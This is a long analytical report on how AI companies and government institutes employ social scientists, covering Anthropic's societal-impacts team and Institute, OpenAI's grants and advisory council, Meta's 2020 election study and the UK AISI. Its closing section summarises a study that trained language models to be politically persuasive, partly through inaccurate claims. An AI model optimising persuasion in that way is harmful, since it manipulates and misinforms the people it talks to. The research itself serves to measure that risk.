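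The societal-impacts team works most closely with the safety team, and their relationship shows what such a route might look like. Before the 2024 US elections, the societal-impacts team built the system for testing how people might misuse Claude and ran regular analyses, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities. The two teams sat a few rows of desks apart and shared a channel for raising concerns. This relationship gave the societal-impacts team no formal say over a launch, and it could weaken if an office move separated them.

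Anthropic has since tried to bring the team's research closer to the models. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, Anthropic sought people to run empirical studies and turn the results into "product improvements and policy campaigns". When it advertised the same job title in early 2026, the post was in a "Models Research Pod", whose members study how Claude behaves in use and work with the fine-tuning team to improve it.

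This addresses the complaint directly, but it makes the unit more like an embedded team. The later advertisement asks for someone who contributes to the team's priorities "rather than coming in with a fixed agenda". That is reasonable in a job advertisement, but a researcher who mostly evaluates the model's answers has less time to ask whether the product should exist in its current form.

By November 2026 Anthropic was saying that the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Its description does not link specific findings to specific changes, so this remains a claim about how the team works.

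The last limit is that the data don't show what happens after people use Claude. Clio can show that many people ask for help with a resignation letter, but not how many of them resign or whether they regret it. McCain said that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". Until September 2025, the team had also published only on consumer use, although businesses also use Claude heavily.

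Interviews can fill part of this gap, because people can tell an interviewer what they did after closing the chat. Anthropic has built a version of Claude that interviews people, and reports that almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in one study. But all the participants were Claude users who chose to answer, so the study missed people who had given up on AI and people whose jobs were affected by AI they didn't use. Participants also can't know what their lives would have been like without Claude. Finding that out would take a comparison group, ideally in an RCT.

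### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the societal-impacts team into a larger unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with the Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous the company's models could be, and the Economic Research team, which studies jobs and growth. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, became the Institute's head with the title Head of Public Benefit.

Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute started with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year. Its recruits included Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist from Google DeepMind who would lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia.

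Clark had led Anthropic's public policy work for more than five years, but that work stayed outside the Institute, in a separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck. The division makes sense in principle, because Heck's team argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls and energy prices, while the Institute is supposed to report what it finds.

The Institute's May 2026 agenda has four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and AI's role in AI research. The third area belongs mainly to the societal-impacts team. Its questions include how to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI, and how much Claude's constitution influences the model's behaviour in use. The second question is useful to watch because a good answer could embarrass the company.

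The first major publication, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, came out in June and used unpublished company data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic's publication called for a way for the major AI powers to slow or pause development together.

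In October the economics side published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. It found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring than before. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The hiring figures provide evidence on the agenda's question of how people will become experts if AI takes over junior tasks. A study of one unusual company can't show what will happen elsewhere, but nobody outside the company could have done it.

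The original teams still exist after the merger. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed Societal Impacts, Economics and the Frontier Red Team separately, each with its own publications. It is less clear who runs the Institute from day to day. The Deep Dive described Marina Favaro, Clark's co-author on the June report, as the Institute's head. In November Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) still described Clark as leading it.

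### More influence or more publicity?

The change gave the researchers a more powerful backer. Ganguli had no regular contact with Amodei, the chief executive, but Clark is a co-founder. He told Field that he and Amodei had talked the week before and agreed that openness mattered even when it caused bad publicity. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could give the researchers an audience with more authority than the product teams.

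The increase in resources is harder to judge. Most of the 30 people came from the three existing teams, so that figure overstates the growth. The Institute also has no guaranteed share of computing power. Clark said that, outside the main training runs, Anthropic allocates it week by week according to "what seems most important". He expected no conflict, but a long study of users could easily lose computing time in the week before a product launch.

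Plenty of evidence also points to a move towards public communication. Clark is a former journalist whose first job at OpenAI was in communications, according to Expansión. At the launch, Anthropic said it was hiring a small staff to connect the parts of the research agenda and "broadcast our work to the world". eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* compared the new body to a "policy intelligence unit" rather than a conventional safety team.

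Anthropic announced the Institute days after suing the US government, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Clark said the company had been planning it for a while and that he had been considering such a role since November. He also acknowledged the commercial benefit, telling Field that "people tend to buy trust" and describing safety research as a "profit center".

The Institute has reached people outside the company. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, treated the June report as arguably the most important of several recent developments involving Anthropic. In September, Clark discussed the risks of AI on national radio with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

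The company has also used the interview study to promote AI, although the researchers asked people about their fears too. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, illustrates AI's benefits with replies from a lawyer who had begun to read *Hamlet* and a worker who had time to cook with their mother.

The research still has value. A company that sells AI would be unlikely to promote it with a report calling for a way to pause AI development, although customers can also learn from the report how capable Claude is. The workforce study also contains both unfavourable and favourable findings. It reports a smaller share of junior posts in technical hiring, but also more code per employee and more sales per representative.

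The evidence of influence inside the company is much weaker. In the agenda, Anthropic gives two examples of how the Institute might shape its decisions. One is the release of data such as the Economic Index, which the societal-impacts team had started before the Institute existed. The other is analysis of cyber threats that informs Project Glasswing, a programme that helps selected organisations secure their software. The threat analysis is a serious contribution, but it comes from security research and shows little about what an economist or psychologist can change.

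So far, the Institute has gained an audience outside Anthropic but has demonstrated less influence inside it. Evidence that a study of dependence or critical thinking had led Anthropic to change Claude would alter that judgement, especially if the change made people use Claude less.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Field wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic's societal-impacts team had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or its other big competitors. Most of them had safety teams for direct harms such as scams and biological weapons. OpenAI also has an economic research team with a narrower subject.

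Google DeepMind may come closest, since Iason Gabriel leads its work on AI and morality. But Observer names people and subjects without giving the team's size, the executive it reports to or the data it can use. Those details would show whether Gabriel's researchers could build something like Clio, or take a finding to someone able to act on it.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that AI companies were hiring philosophers who "probe the issues" and not just people for public relations. He taught Henry Shevlin, whom Google DeepMind hired, so he knows how good at least one of the recruits is. But good researchers can still be placed in a team without influence.

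There is even less to compare at Meta and Microsoft. Observer quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calling the welfare of AI models "a very important topic". It also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about treating AI systems as conscious. These executives' opinions don't show that either company has a separate unit with its own agenda and data.

### Is a separate unit too easy to ignore?

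A separate unit can study questions that belong to no product team. The manager of a coding tool has good reason to study programmers, but less reason to spend months building a system that might reveal dream interpretation, spam networks or differences between languages. Ganguli also values what he calls "team science", in which people with different training work on the same problem, an arrangement that a lone psychologist in an engineering team rarely gets.

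The risk of a separate unit is that the rest of the company carries on as before. Colleagues have to respond when an embedded psychologist objects in a meeting, but a product manager can leave another unit's report unread. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, the introduction to a podcast with Field, raises the possibility that such a team will "look good on paper" until it quietly disappears. It gives the precedent of Meta, which repeatedly put resources into studying the problems of its social networks. The money later seemed to dry up, and the products barely changed to reflect the research.

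Anthropic's team has partly addressed this by building Clio, a tool that staff across the company use. An internal channel shows what each team is doing with it. Colleagues who rely on Clio have a practical reason to stay in touch with the people who understand its errors. The work also brings the researchers into contact with teams that might never read a paper on societal impacts.

But a company can keep using a tool while ignoring the research of the team that built it. The safety team could go on using Clio to find spammers even if nobody acted on the team's later studies of loneliness or work. The more time the researchers spend maintaining the tool for others, the closer they come to a service role, even if they have their own head and budget.

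A unit therefore needs some way to make other teams consider its findings, as well as something useful to offer them. A deadline for accepting, testing or rejecting recommendations would help the unit as much as it would help an embedded researcher. Before a study starts, the unit's head could also ask the product team to name the person who will reply. At Anthropic, Ganguli and Kaplan could use their monthly meeting to go through the findings still awaiting a reply.

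## Paying outside researchers and advisers

A company can also use social scientists without employing them. People with jobs elsewhere can be blunter than staff because the company doesn't control their promotion, but they still depend on it for money, data or invitations to meetings. The table lists four common arrangements, starting with the one that gives the outsider the most control.

| Instrument | Who sets the question | Who holds the data | What the company can veto |
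|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, on a topic the company has chosen | The researcher, who usually has to collect it | Which projects get money, and later only what the grant agreement allows |
| Data-access agreement | The researcher, within what the company's data can answer | The company | Which data leaves the company, and parts of a publication on agreed grounds |
| Part-time residency | The researcher and the host team | The company | Access to data, and often publication |
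| Advisory council | Mostly the company | The company | Any advice it dislikes |

### The genome project's set-aside

In 1988 the biologist James Watson became director of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to map and sequence human DNA. At the press conference announcing his appointment, he said that public money for genetics should also pay for research into its ethical and social implications. *Adapt or perish?*, an article on the history of such funding, describes his statement as sudden and unexpected. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, Watson set the share at 3% of the project's budget and raised it to 5% in 1991.

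This was the original ELSI programme, which formally began in 1990. It made the US National Institutes of Health the largest public funder of bioethics in the world. A fixed share appeals to researchers because they don't have to argue for their budget again whenever the scientists want more equipment.

*We have never been ELSI researchers* lists the programme's early priorities:

- privacy and the fair use of genetic information
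- the introduction of genetic technologies into clinics
- issues surrounding genetics research itself
- education of the public and professionals.

Most of these topics concern what happens after the scientists have done their work. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts that the philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised the programme for this. He thought it did too little to steer the research, and that its place inside the genome project prevented truly independent criticism. A grantee could study how insurers might misuse genetic tests, but had no say in how the project spent the other 95% of its money.

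Critics could also cite Watson's own remarks. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, a review of the programme, he reportedly said at a policy meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, since he also said he wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to lead it. But he also said, more plainly, that the programme "kept us from being attacked".

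Some genome scientists doubted that the arrangement was a good use of the project's money and feared it would suggest that their work needed public scrutiny. Bioethicists worried that the grants would leave them professionally indebted to the project they were supposed to examine, and that they would neglect other problems in medicine that had less funding.

Even so, *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* credits the genome project's ethics programme with helping to set norms on human genetic manipulation and strengthening the rejection of human cloning. The article proposes the same 5% share for research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, but with independent ethics research. The genome project's ethics researchers had plenty of money but no way to get their findings into the project's decisions, and a bigger share of the budget would not have given them one.

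### OpenAI's grants for social science

OpenAI has funded outside research one topic at a time, with a fixed sum for each. Its largest recent programmes for psychologists concern mental health and teenagers.

The mental-health programme opened in December 2025 with up to $2 million. Researchers had less than three weeks to apply, and OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI (2025) capped each grant at $100,000, so the full $2 million would fund 20 projects at that amount. Suggested topics included how people in different cultures express distress and what people who have experienced mental illness find harmful in a chatbot's replies. A panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts chose the winners, whom the announcement does not name.

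OpenAI wanted results that could inform its safety work, such as datasets and scoring guides. A psychologist who writes a guide for scoring a chatbot's replies to grieving users may do a lot of good, but the work is close to a service role. OpenAI has already decided that the chatbot will talk to them, and the psychologist helps it do so better. The programme also covered risks in general, so a more critical study could have qualified. Without a list of the funded projects, outsiders can't tell how many were critical.

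In September 2026 OpenAI offered another $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) allows up to $1 million per project. A grant of that size is enough to follow teenagers over time or run a proper experiment, which few psychologists could do with $100,000. OpenAI invites sociologists and anthropologists as well as psychologists, and accepts qualitative methods.

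The selection criteria can conflict. Reviewers are to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products" and how well it complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. They may also prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. A proposal could meet all of these criteria, but a sociologist who wants to compare teenagers who use chatbots with teenagers who avoid them might be less likely to be selected than one who plans to improve ChatGPT's safeguards.

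Researchers who receive a grant recruit their own participants and hold their own data, so OpenAI can't end a study by withdrawing access. They must send the company an update in early 2027 and a final report. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it, so OpenAI could be the only reader of a dull or unwelcome result. The grant agreement may add further terms, so applicants can't assume that they will be free to publish without review.

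OpenAI also has a grant programme for policy research, described in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. The programme offers $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models. More than 400 people and organisations responded. The credits are useful to researchers who want to test a model on thousands of prompts, but a political scientist can't use them to pay an assistant to help interview officials.

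A company could fairly easily reduce its influence over these grants by letting an outside panel choose the projects and by publishing the list. Even then, nobody at the company would have to act on the results. Nobody had to act on the results of the genome project's grantees either, and company grantees are even further from the engineers.

### Anthropic's data-access pilot

A grant alone doesn't give a psychologist access to data on how people use a chatbot. Companies publish reports on this, but researchers complained to Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, that companies release only the data they want others to see. In 2026 Anthropic tried to address part of this problem by letting three outside groups design studies of Claude's users: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that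 tests advanced AI models.

The groups worked through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio, so they received categories and counts but never saw a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Each group proposed its research questions, and Anthropic's societal-impacts team helped put them in a form that the tool could handle.
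2. The team tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, and the researchers revised them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran each study on its own sample of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude chatbot, and METR studied the programming tool Claude Code.
5. Staff read every category before sharing the results, and altered or removed some.
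6. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the data and send Anthropic a first draft.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient to the company. Accuracy is the easiest of the four grounds to stretch, since a company could call any interpretation it disliked inaccurate. Anthropic says that in this pilot it asked only for corrections to descriptions of how the tool works.

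Anthropic's societal-impacts team also made the final decision on which data to share. Staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories they reviewed for each group, mainly because those categories described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They left in most other evidence of misuse and told the researchers why they made each change. They also removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories.

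The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The group also found that friction was common but often useful, because people clarified their requests after seeing Claude misunderstand them.

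In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Their pattern of absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like that in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. METR's first analysis suggests that newer models save programmers considerably more time than older ones.

All three groups relied on Claude to judge conversations between people and Claude. Anthropic tested how accurately the tool identifies conversation topics, but not how accurately it judges users' emotions or the model's behaviour, and it warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for those judgements. This matters most for the Oxford study. Research on human raters shows that one strong impression can influence a whole set of judgements, which psychologists call the halo effect. If Claude rates a conversation as pleasant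 overall, it may score the model as warm and the user as happy, and the two scores would rise together even if warmth and happiness had no effect on each other.

METR checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against known times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This suggests that Claude can rank tasks by length, but estimates that were all twice too high would correlate just as well.

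Anthropic's own staff can keep revising their questions on Claude data, but the outside groups could not, because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat has more casual and creative conversations than the Claude data, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude data. The researchers could not revise those questions and try again, so they had to rely on guidance on how to interpret the results.

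Anthropic could let outsiders practise on a small set of real Claude results that has been reviewed for privacy, or on conversations it asks some users to donate. It has said only that it is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance.

The choice of partners also limits what other researchers can learn from the pilot. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, without an open competition. The sample left out business customers, so an organisational sociologist could not have used it to study how companies use Claude. Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

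Anthropic published the categories and counts that the researchers received, so anyone can dispute the researchers' interpretation. Before publishing, it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the data. The specialists had two weeks and could not identify any users, though they did link one category to a popular open-source project.

Researchers can also study AI use without asking a company to approve their questions. The AI Observatory, the project that Guo describes, combines seven existing sets of donated conversations. But it covers only people who chose to share their conversations, and they may use AI differently from everyone else, as WildChat's users do.

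### Meta's 2020 election study

Meta had run a much larger collaboration of this kind during the 2020 US election. The political scientist Joshua Tucker and the communication scholar Talia Stroud assembled a team of academics to study Facebook and Instagram with Meta's researchers. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts* gives the team's size as 17 and describes the team's access to data as "no-strings-attached".

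Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the official observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, interviewed 41 people, and read drafts, emails and governing documents. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said that the project should not be a model for others. He wrote that the academics had been independent, but that this was "independence by permission". He explained his judgement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

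The academics made the final decisions on the research design, the analysis and the wording of the papers. Meta paid for the study, but they took no money from the company. They could run experiments that no university could have organised alone, such as measuring what happened when some people deactivated their accounts or saw posts in chronological order. Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke the law or an existing agreement. It also refused to let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could test parts of the existing product but not alternatives that Meta might then have had to consider.

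Meta also kept the raw data. The academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but couldn't explore the data on their own computers, so they had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and understood that Meta had said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have provided some network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

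The order of the papers raised a similar doubt. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they also thought least likely to show large effects, and the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. But the academics had good reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data, and leading journals favour them. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, also found no detectable effect when the researchers removed political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks. This makes it less likely that the early results looked mild only because Meta had influenced the order.

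The experiments could still have missed an effect, because they lasted about three months in the middle of an election campaign, when Wagner thought polarisation was least likely to fall. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, nevertheless presented the first four papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed they did. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, academics who had worked on the studies also disagreed with the company's account. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

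Meta employees outside the research team could not see the results until shortly before publication. This safeguard kept executives from interfering, but it made the research less useful inside the company because the first papers appeared almost three years after the election. Wagner thought the delay made major changes to the platforms before the 2024 election less likely. A company could avoid this problem by giving a named product manager access to the results once the researchers have finalised their analysis and conclusions.

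Anthropic's pilot also gave researchers independence by permission. Anthropic held the data, paid for the analysis and decided what to release, and it can decline to run another study. It reserved fewer explicit grounds for objecting than many companies would, and it released the results much faster than Meta did. But Meta let an outsider, Wagner, watch the process and criticise it in a leading journal, while the published account of how Anthropic treated its partners comes mainly from Anthropic. The Imperial College researchers examined privacy, not independence. A future round could easily include an observer like Wagner, and with only three partners the job would take far less than 500 hours.

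### Residencies and OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

Academics who want raw data from a social-media company often become temporary employees. Meta's academic partners refused because they wanted no financial ties to the company. They could do so partly because they had university money for research assistants and a public-relations firm of their own. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other places could not afford to do the same.

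OpenAI brings outside researchers onto its staff part-time as Economists in Residence. According to OpenAI, they lead their own research and contribute to the company's. The three listed are Annie Liang of Northwestern University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. OpenAI also hosts three graduate students as visiting researchers. Its description of the programme does not cover publication terms or what happens if a resident and the permanent team disagree about a question.

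A professor who is a resident at OpenAI has more protection than an ordinary employee, because they still have a university post if they fall out with the company. A graduate student has less protection than a professor, and may lose a dissertation chapter if the company withdraws the data halfway through. The student's supervisor should therefore settle in advance which results the student can keep using after leaving.

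OpenAI launched a separate programme, the Economic Research Exchange, in June 2026. It has features of a grant, a data-access agreement and a residency. OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000 for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved data under a non-disclosure agreement. A six-month project would therefore get $70,000 and a year-long one $115,000. The researchers or their assistants must do the analysis themselves and may not use OpenAI's economists as a data service.

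Researchers choose their own question, but it must fit the economic research team's priorities. OpenAI suggested ten topics, including how employers redesign jobs around AI, how AI affects household welfare and whether it increases market concentration. Some of these topics could easily produce findings unwelcome to OpenAI. One topic is who is not benefiting from AI. OpenAI's data doesn't cover people who don't use its products, so a researcher would also need a survey or government records. OpenAI gives priority to applicants who have their own unique data, which should help.

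OpenAI never shares conversations with these researchers. They design and analyse their studies independently, but must show the company their intermediate findings and submit their work for review before publishing. OpenAI reviews it for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last criterion is less specific than privacy or legal compliance. It could require a sentence explaining how OpenAI collected the data, or a paragraph on the benefits of AI alongside every finding of job losses.

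Anthropic's pilot agreements were stricter on this point, giving the company no say over content outside the four agreed grounds. OpenAI described its terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may define the review more narrowly. An applicant could ask for a list of permitted objections, a deadline for making them and the right to publish if the deadline passes.

The first group has 14 individuals or teams at universities in the United States, Europe and Japan. OpenAI selected them in the summer of 2026, and the shortest projects last two to six months, so it is too early to judge whether the review changes what they publish. It would be useful evidence if the group published a paper reporting clear harm to some workers and its authors said publicly that OpenAI had required no changes.

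### Advisory councils

Members of an advisory council usually have the least control. They answer questions about work they didn't choose, using material the company selects, and the company can ignore their advice. In return, they may learn about a product before the public does, and they can speak to people with the power to change it.

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The council has eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They include psychologists and specialists in child development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions.

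OpenAI seems to have used some of the council members' advice. Before the council formally existed, the company consulted individual members about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages, which it wanted to feel caring and respectful. Only OpenAI has described these contributions, and they concerned how to build a feature that the company had already decided to build.

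The council also contributed to Trusted Contact, which lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. OpenAI announced the plan in February 2026 in *An update on our mental health-related work*, which also covered lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* credits the council, the American Psychological Association and a network of more than 260 physicians, so nobody outside the company can tell what the council added. The lawsuits also gave OpenAI a reason to act regardless of the council's advice.

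In late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Council members expressed strong reservations. In January 2026 they learned at a meeting with OpenAI's representatives that the company was going ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The members were furious and unanimous in their objections. They warned that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way to use the adult mode.

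Both warnings had some support inside OpenAI. Staff had identified emotional overreliance and compulsive use as risks. The company's age-estimation system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have led to millions of them being treated as adults. OpenAI answered that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that it planned to monitor the long-term effects.

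OpenAI then delayed the feature in March, citing other priorities, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The feature still had no launch date as of September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The outcome matched the council's advice, but the council may not have caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among those who objected. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. OpenAI was also cutting other projects that week, including its video generator Sora.

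The council unanimously opposed the plan in January but could not stop it. If its warning had an effect later, that may be because staff and investors shared its concerns, or because a newspaper had printed the warning. Council members shouldn't have to rely on a leak to influence a decision. OpenAI could have asked for their written advice before deciding, when changing the plan would have been less embarrassing, and recorded its reasons for rejecting the advice.

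In late March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of AI and other technologies. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti, who soon declined his seat. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before its members could give any advice.

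Google wanted its advisers to hold a range of political opinions, but its staff objected to how wide that range was. OpenAI also picked its own advisers, but it chose specialists in a narrower subject, so its staff had less to object to. A broad council needs a selection process that employees and outsiders can accept before they see the names, such as one with open nominations and published criteria.

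## Employing social scientists in government institutes

Psychologists who work for a government have no AI product to sell, but governments have their own priorities and usually need a company's consent to study its newest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented example of a government institute doing social research on AI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

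### The two teams that study people

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes two teams with obvious work for social scientists. One, the Human Influence team, studies how AI could persuade, manipulate or deceive people, or steer them without their noticing, as well as one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. It mostly runs controlled studies with participants, but it also runs surveys. In one survey of more than 1,000 people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

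The Societal Resilience team, new in 2025, set out to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, and to look for large-scale risks such as overreliance, changes in the labour market and markets made unstable by interacting AI agents. Its planned methods include interviews, case studies and field observation as well as statistics. A sociologist or an anthropologist would find more to do there than in the Human Influence team, which would suit an experimental psychologist better.

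Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) in January 2024. Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives misinformation and effects on mental health as examples of the risks the institute would examine. AISI still lists him as research director, alongside its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 argument for involving social scientists in AI safety. Psychologists at AISI therefore have a senior leader who can judge experiments on people, which few researchers embedded in companies can count on. Summerfield also heads the Oxford laboratory that studied Claude's users with Anthropic's data, so he has an academic tie to a company whose models AISI tests. This overlap calls for clear rules on conflicts of interest.

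The leadership above the researchers has changed more often. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were AISI's directors in November 2026, when they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). It is less clear who runs the Human Influence team day to day. One of its researchers, Anna Gausen, has presented its results in public.

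### The persuasion study

The team's best-known study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers came from AISI and four universities.

Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, from a politically balanced set of 707. They also randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

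The first experiment, with 29,560 people, compared models of very different sizes. The second, with 27,605, tested ways of training a model to persuade. The third, with 19,812, applied the findings to newer commercial models.

They tried two kinds of training. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a separate AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

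| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
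| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training (estimate) | 1.6 |
| A reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |

In this study, how a developer trained a model affected its persuasiveness much more than whether it tailored its arguments to each person. Tailoring, which many people fear will let AI persuade voters, helped only a little. Using a reward model made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group that wanted to spread propaganda would not need the largest model.

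Two strategies drawn from psychological theory, appealing to moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the other person's own experience), worked less well than simply instructing the models to be persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

When models made more claims, they also made more errors. The researchers used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's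 *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may make more errors because they run out of reliable facts, though the experiments did not test this.

The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of features would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

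These are large effects for conversations that averaged nine minutes. But the participants had signed up for paid surveys, and nobody knows how many voters would choose to discuss planning law with a chatbot for that long. It is also easier to change someone's answer on a rating scale than to change their vote.

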